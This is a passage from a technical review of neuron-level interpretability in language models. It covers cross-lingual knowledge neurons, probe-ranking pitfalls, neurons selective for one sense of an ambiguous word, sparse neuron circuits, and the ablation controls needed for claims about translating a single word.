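This kind of search can easily miss neurons shared by ten languages. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) defines language-independent knowledge neurons as those found separately in every language, and sets a different threshold for each language because the scores vary widely. Suppose a neuron serves all ten languages, and the search has an independent 80% chance of detecting it in each one. The search would find it in all ten only about 11% of the time. A small overlap therefore wouldn't show that the model stores facts separately for each language. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) tries to make the search more reliable by adding an estimate of uncertainty to the attribution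 scores.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the fact's subject. In Llama-2 models, the neurons they found with English prompts had a similar effect in other languages. Disabling some of them also improved the model's performance on other relations, as one would expect if superposition causes interference. A drop in accuracy on one relation may therefore not show everything a neuron does.

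In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) tracked three multilingual models through training and found that the neurons for a concept gradually became the same across languages. After that, they could steer a model's predictions with neurons identified from Spanish text without making it write in Spanish. The neurons apparently carried the concept but not the language.

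### Informative neurons and the neurons a model uses

Attribution scores at least measure an effect on the answer, but many studies instead train a probe to predict a property and rank neurons by how much they help the probe. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested such rankings in the multilingual models M-BERT and XLM-R, using grammatical properties in nine languages. Their "neurons" are the 768 entries of a word's vector rather than MLP neurons, but the problem they describe affects searches for either kind.

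Two of their neuron rankings come from probes. Another uses no probe and orders neurons by how much their average values differ between, say, singular and plural words. To compare the rankings, they gave each probe only the top-ranked neurons and measured its accuracy.

A probe that used a ranking with the worst neurons first sometimes scored higher than a different probe that used its own best ranking. Accuracy can therefore depend more on the probe than on the choice of neurons. One of the probes also tended to memorise words' labels, which can raise its score even if the neurons don't represent the property.

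Antverg and Belinkov then modified the top-ranked neurons to find out whether the model used them. The ranking made without a probe was better at finding the ones it did use, though it hadn't done especially well in the accuracy tests. The informative neurons partly overlapped with the neurons the model used.

Redundancy could explain part of the difference. If two neurons carry identical information, a method that selects neurons one by one ranks the second low because it adds nothing new, even though the model may use both.

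### Neurons for one sense of a word

Ambiguous words let researchers keep the form of a word fixed while its meaning changes. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used 407 English nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses, like those of *bank*. They measured each MLP neuron's selectivity:

selectivity = |average activation for sense A − average activation for sense B| ÷ standard deviation within the senses

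A neuron with an average activation of 3 on sentences about financial banks and 1 on sentences about river banks, with a standard deviation of 0.8, scores (3 − 1) / 0.8 = 2.5. Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron sense-selective if it scores above 2, and sense-blind if it scores below 0.5 and is more active than the median neuron.

In GPT-2, fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer are sense-selective, but that is still about 290 neurons across the 12 layers. Some could be false positives, because some words have as few as five sentences per sense. With five sentences, slightly more than 1% of neurons would exceed the threshold by chance if activations were normally distributed. With ten, which is close to the study's average, only about 0.03% would.

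The researchers tested what the neurons do by replacing each neuron's activation at the ambiguous word with an average value. They did this for 53 words, with 142 neurons in each group.

| Neurons disabled in GPT-2 | Change in perplexity, sense A | Change in perplexity, sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
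| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result for sense B is clear, since perplexity rose by 2.62 for that sense and hardly changed for the other. The result for sense A is much weaker. Disabling random neurons changed the perplexity for sense A by more than disabling the selective ones did, although in the opposite direction. The difference between the two senses, which is a fairer measure, was 0.66 for the neurons selective for sense A and 0.32 for random neurons, so the effect of the selective neurons was only about twice as specific.

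In another test, GPT-2 predicted words that suit the right sense, such as *loan* for a financial bank, 73% of the time. Disabling the sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for sense-blind neurons. The selective neurons therefore help, but the model can usually distinguish the senses without them.

Other neurons also carry information about the sense. On a separate set of 20 ambiguous words, a classifier that used the most selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons identified the right sense 89.8% of the time, and one that used neurons not selective for sense did so 83.6% of the time. Part of that second score may come from guessing the more common sense.

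The selective neurons also stand out less in larger models. In models with up to 345 million parameters, disabling them changed the output distribution three to five times as much as disabling the same number of random or sense-blind neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, disabling them changed it only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much as disabling those other neurons. One possible reason is that the larger models are more redundant.

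The study's main finding is that two uses of the same word with different meanings activated more similar sets of neurons than two synonyms did. This held in all nine models tested, which had up to 70 billion parameters. A neuron that is active for both senses of *bank* may therefore be detecting the word itself rather than combining two unrelated concepts in superposition. Disabling it could harm the translation of *bank* in both senses without affecting what the model knows about banks when a prompt says "lender".

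### Small circuits of ordinary neurons

Instead of asking which neurons a model can't do without, researchers can ask how few it can manage with. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". Their score is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. They selected the neurons with the highest attribution and evaluated this circuit in two ways:

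faithfulness = (score with only the circuit working − score with all neurons disabled) ÷ (intact score − score with all neurons disabled)

completeness = (score with only the circuit disabled − score with all neurons disabled) ÷ (intact score − score with all neurons disabled)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the score is 4 in the intact model and 0 with every neuron disabled. If the score is 3.6 with only the circuit working and 0.4 with only the circuit disabled, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

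About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough to bring both measures close to their ideal values. Completeness is particularly useful because it can reveal backups. If neurons outside the circuit could produce the right verb on their own, the score would stay high after the circuit was disabled.

Even a circuit that passes both tests can leave out neurons that take part. In the five-neuron example, B and C form a perfect circuit for *eau*. The model can recognise the word with them and can't without them, because D alone isn't enough. But B and D would pass the same tests, and so would C and D. The results show that a small set of neurons can be enough, not that the model has only one such set or that the other neurons are inactive.

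The tests also disable only MLP neurons, so the attention heads can still contribute. Subject-verb agreement is a choice between two forms, and many sentences can share that choice, whereas translating *fleur* requires distinguishing 花 from thousands of other words.

Arora and colleagues also studied questions with more possible answers, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found 257 neurons with high attribution for this question. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

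Changing the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group could make the model name the state instead of the capital in most of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that a single neuron can control a step in the computation. But the same neuron affects many different capitals, so it can't be what links Texas to Austin. One neuron in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'", which suggests that it isn't specific to Austin either.

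### Controls for a claim about one word

Suppose a researcher finds neurons that seem to translate the French *vélo* ("bicycle") into Chinese as 自行车, and disabling them makes the right answer less likely. The researcher can also test related translations, such as those of the French synonym *bicyclette* and the German *Fahrrad*. The table shows what to expect if the neurons serve only one purpose and the model has no backups for them.

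| What the neurons provide | *vélo* → 自行车 | *bicyclette* → 自行车 | *Fahrrad* → 自行车 | *vélo* → "bicycle" | *fleur* → 花 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct link from *vélo* to 自行车 | Worse | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| The word form *vélo* | Worse | Same | Same | Worse | Same |
| The concept of a bicycle | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse | Same |
| The Chinese word 自行车 | Worse | Worse | Worse | Same | Same |
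| Chinese output in general | Worse | Worse | Worse | Same | Worse |
| Processing that every prompt needs | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |

The original translation gets worse in every row, so measuring it alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Testing the synonym *bicyclette* separates damage to the word's form from damage to its meaning. Translating *vélo* into English separates damage to the meaning from damage to the Chinese word. Testing unrelated words such as *fleur* shows whether the damage extends to other vocabulary, but this requires many words because any one of them might share a neuron with *vélo*.

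The researcher also needs to disable many random sets of neurons from the same layers, each with as many neurons as the chosen set and similar levels of activity. If a hundred random sets lower the probability of 自行车 by 0 to 6 percentage points, a drop of 5 points from disabling the chosen neurons is only weak evidence that they matter more than others. Disabling the chosen neurons in groups as well as singly would help reveal the kind of redundancy that protects *eau*.

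Finally, the researcher should compare the full output distributions, for instance with the KL divergence:

KL(intact ‖ disabled) = Σ p ln(p ÷ q)

Here p and q are a token's probabilities before and after the neurons are disabled, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Like perplexity, the KL divergence can be equally high whether the model switches to 汽车 ("car") or to the English "bicycle", so the researcher also has to check which tokens gained probability. On ordinary text unrelated to bicycles, the divergence should be no higher than when random neurons are disabled.
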